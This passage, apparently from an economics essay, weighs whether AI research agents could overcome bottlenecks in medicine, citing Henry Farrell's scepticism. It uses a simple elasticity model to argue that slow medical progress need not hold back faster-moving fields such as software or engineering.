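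The political scientist Henry Farrell objects to the premise. In his newsletter Programmable Mutter, he argues that language models imitate reasoning, and that training them on ever more data is unlikely to produce genius. He also cites Ramani and Wang's reasons to doubt that AI could get round the bottlenecks. Farrell never claimed that language models were useless, and this kind of imitation now seems likely to be of some use to science, since research agents can search databases, suggest experiments and find patterns that biologists consider interesting. Those abilities are still far short of what millions of Nobel-level researchers could do.

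### Whether slow medicine means slow change elsewhere

Slow progress in medicine would hold back the rest of the economy if other industries needed new treatments in order to grow, but few do. Health care accounts for about 18% of US economic output. Suppose that everything else became ten times as productive while health care didn't improve at all. At an elasticity of 0.5, total output would rise by a factor of

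1 / (0.18 + 0.82/10) ≈ 3.8

and health care would take up about 69% of spending. Medicine would be a serious weak link in such an economy, but people would still live through enormous change.

Critics can use medicine as an example of what will slow other fields, but only fields with similar obstacles. Mathematicians and programmers can check much of their work on a computer. Engineers have to build and test batteries, but they don't need volunteers or an ethics committee's approval to run one until it fails. Medicine is probably a better guide to education, where it can also take years to find out whether a new method helped.

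AI could also ease the bottleneck within medicine by automating experiments so that more can be done. The earlier table kept the number of experiments fixed. If computing and experiments both increase tenfold, output increases tenfold at any elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in computing multiplies output by 2.0 if the number of experiments stays fixed, and by 9.5 if it increases fivefold.

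Running more experiments at once doesn't make any of them finish sooner, so robots could transform research on bacteria long before they made much difference to studies of lifespan. If the economy grew 30% a year, it would double in about 2.6 years, before the first group of mice in a lifespan study had grown old.
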